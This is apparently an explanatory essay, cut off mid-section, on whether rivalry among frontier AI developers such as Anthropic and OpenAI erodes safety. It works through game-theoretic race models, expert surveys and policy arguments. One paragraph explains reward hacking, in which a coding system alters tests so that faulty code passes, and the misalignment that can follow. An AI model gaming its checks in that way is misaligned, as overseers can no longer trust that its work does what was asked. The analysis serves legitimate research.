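# Does more competition among AI developers cause safety failures?

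## What do competitive pressure and safety-relevant failure mean?

Frontier developers build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot are some months behind. They compete for customers, capital, chips, researchers and technical leadership. Their own executives say the systems could do great harm. For about a decade, researchers have argued that competition makes developers less careful. Other people think it mainly brings better and cheaper products sooner, and some of them want more competition.

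The dispute has practical stakes. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that industry insiders thought the race between labs, companies and countries might be incompatible with safety. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legal limits binding every developer, and the heads of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

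### Where the pressure comes from

Competitive pressure is the gain a developer expects from being faster than its rivals and the loss it expects from being slower. Because the pressure depends on what a developer expects, a rumour of a rival's launch can hurry it as much as the launch itself.

Competitive pressure may depend more on how close a company's rivals are than on how many it has. A company with one strong competitor a week behind is under more pressure to hurry than a company with nine weak ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that AI may be a race without a finishing line, in which companies run simply to stay ahead, and that the larger a front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Leads are now short. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed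 ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Another part of competitive pressure is the prize, meaning what the winner gets and the others do not. An early leader can lock in customers and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. It is uncertain how large this advantage is in AI. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers do better in many industries because they copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They add that a weak first-mover advantage would make a race to the bottom on safety less likely.

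Investors also put pressure on developers. Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, so it would lose a lot by waiting. In its stock-market filing, quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned that its own precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. But a company can still choose to delay under this kind of pressure. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training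 the next flagship model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The remaining source of competitive pressure is rivalry between states. Because governments see AI as strategically important, this rivalry can put pressure on companies even where the commercial rewards are small.

People can deliberately increase most of these pressures. Investors can fund new entrants. A developer can publish its model for anyone to download, which helps others catch up with the leaders but may also make leading less profitable, since few customers pay for what they can get free. Legislators can repeal a limit on development speed or a safety requirement that binds every developer, which lets a company gain ground by skipping tests. A company can time a launch to spoil a rival's. Some of these moves raise one source of pressure while lowering another, so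 "more competition" is not a single quantity, which is partly why formal models of races disagree about its effects.

### Who wants more of it

One group fears monopoly. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because audits and assessments are fixed costs that big labs can absorb and small ones cannot. He was objecting to rules rather than calling for more intense competition, but fewer barriers mean more rivals. The general case for competition is strong. Price wars hurt sellers but help buyers, and antitrust law exists to keep them possible. AI buyers have benefited in this way, with the price of AI text processing down 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak.

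The case weakens when the harm falls on people who are neither sellers nor buyers, which economists call an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. In AI, the hazard externality is the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores. Competition can cut prices while leaving this danger unchanged or making it worse.

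A smaller group expects a crisis to force change. Some of its members draw on accelerationism, a family of views on which people should speed up capitalism and technological change rather than resist them. Others, more practically, want a warning shot, which is a failure serious enough to alarm people but limited enough to leave time to act. This group needs competition to cause failures, whereas people who want cheap AI or national victory hope that it doesn't.

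### The national-race argument

The most developed case for more pressure concerns nations, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it out carefully before attacking it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The argument assumes that

- AGI is feasible soon;
- controlling it while competitors do not gives a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else;
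- a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage;
- some rival, usually China, is racing or will race.

If all four hold, the United States should avoid slowing its own developers and try to slow its competitors. Supporters add that it is better to get AGI's benefits sooner, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, and that AGI and the advantage will be close once AI speeds up AI research. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

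Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the dispute as a game between countries A and B. The numbers are A's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | As race advocates see it | After counting the added risks | After doubting the advantage too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. With the advocates' numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both players to race, although both would prefer that neither did.

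The first change to the numbers, from 2 to 1 when both race, reflects the risks. Making AGI do what its developers intend would prevent only one of the five catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Preventing most of these requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time and some openness, while racers hurry and keep secrets. The second change, from 4 to 3 for racing alone, reflects doubts about winning. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival, and the rival can steal the model or sabotage the data centre first.

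They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. On the final numbers, racing never does worse than restraint and does better if the other side races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. However, mutual restraint is now an equilibrium as well. They also note that extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the value of "both race" could drop below zero, and racing would be a mistake even against a rival that races.

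Much therefore depends on whether the rival's choice is fixed, and their argument seems stronger on this point. A country that races convinces its opponent that racing is necessary, so believing in a race can bring one about. In 2025, they thought no true AGI race was under way, since governments invested little and researchers still moved between countries. They prefer agreements with verification and penalties, which would lower the payoff from racing alone and so break the tie in the table. They also discuss deterrence through threats of sabotage, but expect it to be temporary and possibly unstable.

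ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds a reason to doubt that slowing down means losing. It roughly estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow closely, for instance by learning from American models' outputs and proven methods. If American labs held models back, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, though limits on American computing power would still shrink the lead.

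### From less effort to catastrophe

People who say that competition makes AI less safe may have any of several outcomes in mind. It helps to put them on a ladder:

1. **Less safety effort.** The developer gives less time, money, computing power or staff to making and keeping a system safe.
2. **Shortened tests.** It releases a model, or puts it to work internally, after fewer or briefer checks.
3. **Weakened commitments.** It loosens a promise, such as a published rule to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of danger.
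4. **Incidents.** A safeguard or a model fails in use and does harm, or nearly does.
5. **Catastrophe.** Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, count more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word for 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

A safety-relevant failure is a lapse in testing, safeguards or model behaviour that causes serious harm or makes it more likely. A shortened test counts only if it misses dangers the full test would have caught. Fewer testing hours are therefore not enough to show a failure, since a company may cut them because its tests have improved. Even a careful company may have an incident because nobody yet knows how to test for the fault, so an incident alone does not show that the company neglected safety.

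The definition of safety-relevant failure includes model behaviour because developers do not write that behaviour line by line. They shape much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the results, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a system can earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, a programming system that should repair faulty code might instead alter the tests so that the faulty code passes. If such habits spread beyond the task, the result is misalignment, a difference between what the system tends to do and what its developers intend. Competition could contribute by leaving developers less time to find these habits, or by leading them to train systems on the task of beating rivals.

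### Speed and danger

Suppose rivalry brings every capability level forward by a year, and the system at each level is exactly as dangerous as it would have been without the rivalry. Competition would then only speed up development, and people would meet the same hazards and benefits a year sooner.

The danger of a system depends partly on what people have learned by the time it arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they learn less from each. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models takes eighteen months to work out. It will be ready if the models that need it are two years away, but not if they are one year away. A developer could spend the same money and run the same tests in both cases and still release a more dangerous system in the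 second. Constant safety effort per model therefore doesn't show that competition has only made development faster.

Race advocates reply that safety research advances with the models. To the extent that this is true, slowing the models also slows the research, and little is lost by developing them faster. This reply and the argument it answers are probably both partly true, but nobody has measured well how much each is. In either case, legislation does not speed up when model development does.

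### What expert assessments say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI safety with guidance from over 100 experts. It says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. Countries may face the same trade-off. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work over time. The report's passage on competition describes incentives but does not measure how far companies have given in to them.

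In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in three rounds, showing them each other's anonymous answers between rounds. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards, and a 7 percent chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. This drop was among the largest for any risk, which may mean that the experts think the problem is tractable, or only that the estimate had more room to fall because it started high.

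These figures should be read with caution because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than others and have no record as forecasters. More importantly, the description they rated already included the causal claim: a race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Their ratings therefore show how bad they expect such a race to be, but not whether rivalry has that effect. The panel gave power centralisation almost the same severity, 3.47, so concern about a race does not imply support for a monopoly.

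### What a causal claim would have to show

The claim that more competition causes safety failures means that, with less competition and equally capable AI, there would have been fewer or milder failures. Capability has to be held equal because technical progress attracts rivals and investors and also makes systems more dangerous, so competition and safety failures would rise together even if neither affected the other.

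For competition to have caused a failure, the pressure must also have risen, the developer must have changed its conduct in response, and that change must have made harm more likely. Anthropic's warning to investors shows that the company sees a trade-off, but not that it cut a test. Even when the first two conditions are met, the third may not be. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or find all their dangerous capabilities before release, so a developer with no competitors and no need to rush would still have some of the same accidents.

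Finally, the claim that competition causes safety failures is about its net effect. Competition can encourage care as well as haste, because customers who can choose between suppliers may leave a company whose products cause problems. The claim can still hold if the push towards haste is stronger. It requires only that competition make serious harm more likely, not that competition be the only cause or that every race end badly.

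## Why would rivalry lead a developer to spend less on safety?

A developer that skimps on safety endangers itself as well as other people, so it needs a strong reason to do it. Game theorists have proposed two explanations. A developer may cut precautions because a close rival would otherwise overtake it, or careless developers may win more often, which leads others to copy them. Their models show which conditions must hold for rivalry to reduce safety, but they contain no data about real companies, and several of those conditions are doubtful for AI.

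### A leader with a close rival

The older explanation comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If the winner's safety level is 0.3, its AI has a 30 percent chance of working and a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

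A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus *enmity* if another team's AI works. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's win, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then depends on what the runner-up would do:

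1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* minus the leader's lead in capability.
2. By overtaking, the runner-up therefore gets a payoff of just under *s* − lead, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. By staying behind, it gets (1 − enmity) × *s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − enmity.
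4. Overtaking pays if *s* − lead is greater than (1 − enmity) × *s*, which is the same as saying that *s* is greater than lead ÷ enmity.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it.

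With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 95 percent. With enmity at 0.5 and the same lead of 0.2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At that level of enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more would reduce the chance of disaster to zero.

In this scenario, the runner-up does harm by being close enough to win, which forces the leader to hurry, even though the runner-up never builds the dangerous system itself.

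The formula is slightly optimistic when enmity is below 1, because it gives the safest of several equilibria. In the earlier example, with enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, if the leader wins ties, it could also be stuck at safety 0.3 because the runner-up has chosen 0.1. The leader would lose if it took any more care, and the runner-up has no reason to change because it is losing anyway. But the runner-up would regret winning with so little safety, so this outcome is less plausible than the one in the formula.

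### More teams and more information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the number of teams affects the risk of disaster only by changing the leader's lead over the second-best team. An entrant that ends up in third place or lower therefore doesn't change the risk. The model gives each team a random capability between zero and some maximum, so the top two tend to be closer together when there are more teams. On average, the lead is the maximum divided by one more than the number of teams. If the maximum and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

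The effect of a gap between rivals may depend on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competing states, and in it a country that is behind and only moderately hostile catches up before using a risky technology. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises that work as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

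Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns information. They compare teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that don't know even that. A team in complete ignorance must weigh a slightly better chance of winning against the added danger if it wins. It settles on a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by enmity times the number of teams, again capped at 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at enmity 1:

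| What each team knows | Two teams, maximum 1 | Five teams, maximum 1 | Two teams, maximum 2 | Five teams, maximum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lower in the right half of the table because capability varies more between teams there, so dropping precautions is less likely to decide the race. Risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take most of the risks, and they seldom win. If they know every team's capability, even a very capable leader takes risks when the runner-up is close.

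However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and maximum capability are both low. And when teams know only their own capability, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

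This result does not justify secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and their result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that rule, so a better score only improves a state's odds. Rivals then compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. In their model, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are almost certain to decide the race.

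They expect a small lead to matter most when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, since everyone then knows how to turn resources into progress. That may describe improving a familiar kind of AI model better than searching for a conceptual breakthrough. If so, the older warning about information could still apply to much of today's competition.

### Carelessness by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. The model therefore doesn't assume that companies calculate an equilibrium, which they rarely do. Developers race over a number of rounds. A safe developer spends money on safety in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one spends nothing on safety and moves faster. Both earn income along the way, and whoever finishes first gets a large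 prize, or half of it in a tie. A developer that is always unsafe has a certain probability of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In the basic version this risk is private, meaning that the setback hurts nobody else.

If the race is short, the prize dwarfs the income from each round, and the outcome depends on the private risk and the speed advantage:

- Developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if the private risk is above 1 − 1/speed.
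- Safe play is more likely than unsafe play to take over the population only if the private risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed).

The 3 is the ratio of an unsafe developer's winnings to a safe developer's, added up over both kinds of rival. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of half a prize. The unsafe developer also collects its winnings faster.

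If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. At risks between them, all developers would be better off safe, but unsafe play spreads. Han and colleagues illustrate this range with a private risk of 60 percent, a race of 100 rounds and a prize of 10,000. The developers divide an income of 4 per round, and safety costs 1. An unsafe developer has a 50 percent chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's income. Under their payoff formulas, two safe developers average 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones average 30.6. But when an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe developer averages 60.5 and the safe one 1.8. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that race advocates see between nations, but between companies.

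Developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move do not help much, because by the time they see the rival cut corners, they are a round behind and lose the prize. More competitors make things worse. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer, which then wins.

In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care about steady income. An unsafe developer then loses more by being caught or copied than it gains from speed. Safe play becomes common, sometimes more common than is most profitable for the developers. With the same income and safety cost and no monitoring, conditionally safe play has the advantage over unsafe play when the private risk is above 25 percent, but developers would earn more if all were unsafe until that risk reaches 50 percent.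 Han and colleagues conclude that regulators would sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in such a race. Because the advice depends on the length of the race, a regulator would have to know how far away the prize is, and developers disagree about that.

In this basic model, every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks where they compete with and copy only their neighbours. The results hardly change when each developer has the same number of neighbours, as on a grid. Unsafe play becomes much rarer in short races when a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, although the dilemma doesn't disappear.

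Uneven networks improve safety in this version of the model because of their hubs, the best-connected developers. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a safe hub with safe neighbours probably scores very highly and other developers copy it. Making the hubs permanently safe strengthens the effect. But the benefit nearly vanishes if Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, on the assumption that links are costly to maintain. In long races, uneven networks can also increase unsafe behaviour even where safety would be better for everyone.

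It is unclear how reassuring this is for frontier AI. The simulations involve about a hundred to a thousand developers, whereas the leading companies are few and nearly all compete with one another, which is closer to the fully connected case, where the network does not help. The result may apply better to the wider industry, where many small firms follow the practices of a few large ones.

### When careful companies would still cut corners

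Both models make it look as though developers want to be reckless, whereas Askell and colleagues ask when companies that would prefer to be careful would still cut corners. They call this a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all of them invested responsibly, but each thinks it is in its own interest not to, given what it expects the others to do. Rivalry doesn't create this problem if companies would be careful whatever their rivals did.

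In this analysis, a company invests responsibly if it expects a higher payoff from doing so, given how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Five factors make this condition easier to meet. The numbers in brackets are from the race above with 60 percent private risk.

- **High trust.** Each company is more confident that the other will be careful.
- **Shared upside.** Being careful together is worth more (51).
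- **Low exposure.** The only careful company loses less (it gets 1.8).
- **Low advantage.** The only careless company gains less (it gets 60.5).
- **Shared downside.** Being careless together is worse (30.6).

Applying this rule to the payoffs from Han and colleagues shows how much trust can do to make developers act safely. The last column shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will act safely before it is better off doing the same.

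| Private risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 | No level is enough |
| 70% | 51 | 23.0 | 45.4 | 1.8 | 79% |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 | 14% |

At 60 percent, trust doesn't help, because a developer that knows its rival will be safe has even more to gain by being unsafe. A penalty of 20 per round on every unsafe developer would lower the confidence needed to 46 percent. At 70 percent, unsafe play still spreads by imitation, but two developers that trust each other enough can both stay safe, and neither would gain by switching to unsafe play. Whether executives should build trust or lobby for penalties therefore depends on payoffs that nobody has measured for AI.

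Askell and colleagues also ask why companies in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, do not race to the bottom on safety whenever speed is valuable. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expect these incentives to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on third parties. A company also can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters.

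Industries can also set their own standards. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that most observers consider less successful. They suggest the nuclear scheme works better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends that AI companies correct exaggerated beliefs about how opposed their interests are, do joint research on safety, and open themselves to more outside scrutiny. It also recommends rewards for meeting high standards or penalties for falling short. Companies could do all this and still compete on research and products. As one example of an attempt to avoid a harmful race, the paper cites OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious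 project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly may find it easier to cooperate than a single game suggests, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. A sudden leap in capability would remove this deterrent, because the company that made the leap might never need its rivals' cooperation again. A game with only two options, being careful or skimping on safety, is also too simple. Companies can be careful to different degrees, they may skimp without meaning to, and rivals may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

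*Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes the related criticism that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so the model leaves out whether they can observe one another or coordinate over time. Whether people under pressure behave as any of these equations predict is also an open question that only experiments can settle.

### If nobody wins outright

Both founding models give the prize to whoever finishes first. In practice, several companies sell similar AI systems at the same time, and the leader changes often. *Racing to the Precipice* can represent this as lower enmity, since losing matters less to a company that will still have a good business afterwards. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum of 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the winner's advantage as an explicit variable, ranging from nothing to everything.

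Companies could also agree to share the prize. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose each pledges half, and values donated money at 60 percent of what it would be worth if the developer kept it. Under their formula, enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster drops from 80 to 68 percent. The clause works only if every developer signs it and believes that the winner will pay, which would be hard to guarantee if the winner had become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

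Having several surviving companies also has a drawback, however, if those a few months behind the frontier can build dangerous systems too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter as well, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Each competitor then bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit, so each takes too few.

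### If safety costs little speed

The argument that rivalry reduces safety depends heavily on the assumption that safety slows a developer down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer that goes from no safety to complete safety loses exactly one unit of capability. If it lost only a quarter of a unit, the runner-up would have to give up four times as much safety to close the same gap. With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 percent instead of 80. Safety methods that slow developers down less therefore help even if the rivalry is just as fierce.

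Some safety work may not slow development at all, because customers want systems that do as they're told. Askell and colleagues make a weaker assumption than the other models do, namely that spending on responsible development adds less speed than other available spending would. This could be true even if responsible development adds some speed. A company that could progress faster by using the same researchers and chips for other work would still be under pressure to move them.

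In the model, safety only slows a team down, which also affects what one can learn from the 80 percent figure. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, since it loses nothing by waiting. All the danger in the model therefore comes from competition, by Armstrong and colleagues' design, whereas a real monopolist would still have some accidents. The model can't show how much of the existing danger rivalry explains, though it can show how rivalry might add to it.

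### Who suffers the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so a runner-up can't protect itself by staying behind. If a leader's disaster instead left the runner-up unharmed, and staying behind was always worth 1 minus enmity, the same derivation would give a leader's safety of lead + 1 − enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would be 0.7, compared with 0.4 when everyone suffers. A rival that can escape the consequences has less reason to overtake, so the leader can be more careful. At an enmity of 1 the change makes no difference, because staying behind is worth nothing to the runner-up in either case.

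Han and colleagues test the same question by making safe developers lose some or all of their earnings when a careless rival has a disaster. This has little effect in short races, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize. In long races it makes unsafe play more common, because being careful no longer protects a developer's earnings. They infer that, at least in long races, holding careless developers responsible for bad outcomes limits unsafe play.

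Neither model counts people outside the race. This matters most where Han and colleagues advise against regulation. If the private risk is 20 percent in their short race, unsafe developers average a payoff of 61.2 per round and safe ones 51, so unsafe development raises what they call social welfare, which is only the developers' average payoff. If each disaster also harmed millions of people who owned no share of the prize (a hazard externality), the developers would behave as before, and the public could lose far more than the companies gained.

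## Do more rivals, larger prizes or more resources make a race riskier?

New developers can enter a race, the prize can grow, or investors can give every developer more money and chips. People would call any of these more competition, but they may not all affect safety in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues' model does little to distinguish them, because an extra team matters in it only if it narrows the leader's lead, and the model doesn't include money. Two economic models from 2026 distinguish them more fully.

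### Splitting the same resources among more developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study developers that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a developer's chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe, but AGI then takes longer to arrive. They find that when more developers share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

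A simplified race of this kind, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that a developer gains 1 if it builds a safe AGI, loses 1 if anyone's AGI causes a catastrophe, and gets 0 if a rival builds a safe one. The chance that an AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of resources that its developer put into speed. Each developer finishes at a random time, which comes sooner on average if it spends more on speed, and it values the outcome 5 percent less for each year it has to wait. Suppose also that the whole pool of resources, if it all went into speed, would produce AGI in two years on average. In equilibrium:

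- a single developer with the whole pool puts 14 percent into speed and takes about 14 years;
- two developers that split the pool put 22 percent into speed, and one of them finishes in about nine years;
- four developers put 26 percent into speed, and one finishes in under eight years.

The single developer accepts some danger because it would rather have AGI sooner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it would accept none, because waiting has no downside there. When four developers share the pool, each has an extra reason to hurry, because moving money into speed takes some of the chance of winning away from the other three, and it doesn't take their loss into account.

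### When AGI is a bad bet and developers race anyway

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a developer can expect to gain from AGI being built only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, developers race even though they expect to lose.

In the simplified race, the critical size is three developers, the number at which each breaks even. Each puts 25 percent of its resources into speed, and the chance of a catastrophe is 25 percent. Each developer has a third of the remaining 75 percent, so its chance of winning safely is also 25 percent. With two developers, each is more likely to win safely than to suffer a catastrophe. With four, each has about an 18 percent chance of winning safely and a 26 percent chance of catastrophe.

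None of the four developers would gain by dropping out, because the other three would carry on. A developer that dropped out would give up its 18 percent chance of winning and still face most of the danger. As Dziuda put it in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This could explain why some executives warn that AI may be catastrophic while they spend billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita says in the same article that their calls for regulation may not be purely public-spirited, because a rule that binds everyone frees each company from the pressure to sacrifice safety. David Sacks suspects a different self-interested motive, that the rules would help big companies against small ones. The model can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and both could be true of the same company.

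*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, treating investment in AGI as an option that a company can use now or later. It finds a "suicide region", where companies deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. Making the catastrophe larger does not stop them, because each still wants the decisive advantage for itself. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that ruins it, as Askell and colleagues noted, but the same fault might cause either a catastrophe or a smaller accident. If a company can't tell beforehand which will happen, it has to take its liability for the smaller accident seriously, and avoiding the fault prevents both.

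### More resources for each developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors and reverses at the critical market size. The simplified race behaves in the same way. In the middle column below, a developer that put everything into speed would need 20 years on average to reach AGI. In the last column, every developer has ten times as much money, so it would need two.

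| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe, low resources | Chance of catastrophe, ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

With one or two developers, the race tends to end well for each of them. Extra resources make that outcome arrive sooner, so each developer has more to lose by rushing and ruining it. AGI is coming fairly soon anyway, so developers can put some of the extra resources into safety.

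With four or more developers, the race tends to end badly for all of them, and extra resources also bring that outcome closer. Finishing first becomes more urgent, so each developer puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

The size of these effects comes from the invented numbers, but the reversal matters for policy. A government that restricts chips to make AI safer could make it more dangerous if only a few developers are racing and they respond by cutting safety. To avoid this, the government would need to know the critical size, which in the simplified race depends on how the value of winning compares with the loss from a catastrophe. Nobody has measured either for AI.

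### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of an AI race to try to estimate how much of the race's speed comes from the prize. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI helps with its own development, so progress accelerates. A developer that puts half of its computing power into capability research takes 18 months to complete the takeoff, with about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and three for the second.

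Risk comes from using a capable system, which adds some every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds some with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64 percent.

Delay therefore means that people know more by the time each level arrives, but also that they spend longer living with it. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. (A cumulative hazard of 12 percent means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, because a catastrophe can happen only once.) At the racing speed, an extra month's knowledge removes about 11 percentage points of cumulative hazard and the extra exposure adds a little under 3, so the value of a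 month is 8.3 percentage points.

If safety research taught people nothing, a month of delay would have negative value at every speed in this calibration, and nobody would have a reason to slow down. Gan also assumes that safety research produces as much knowledge per month when AI models are weak as when they are strong. Race advocates dispute this, saying that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Someone who agrees with them should expect delay to be worth less than Gan's figures suggest.

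### Why a racing developer refuses the delay
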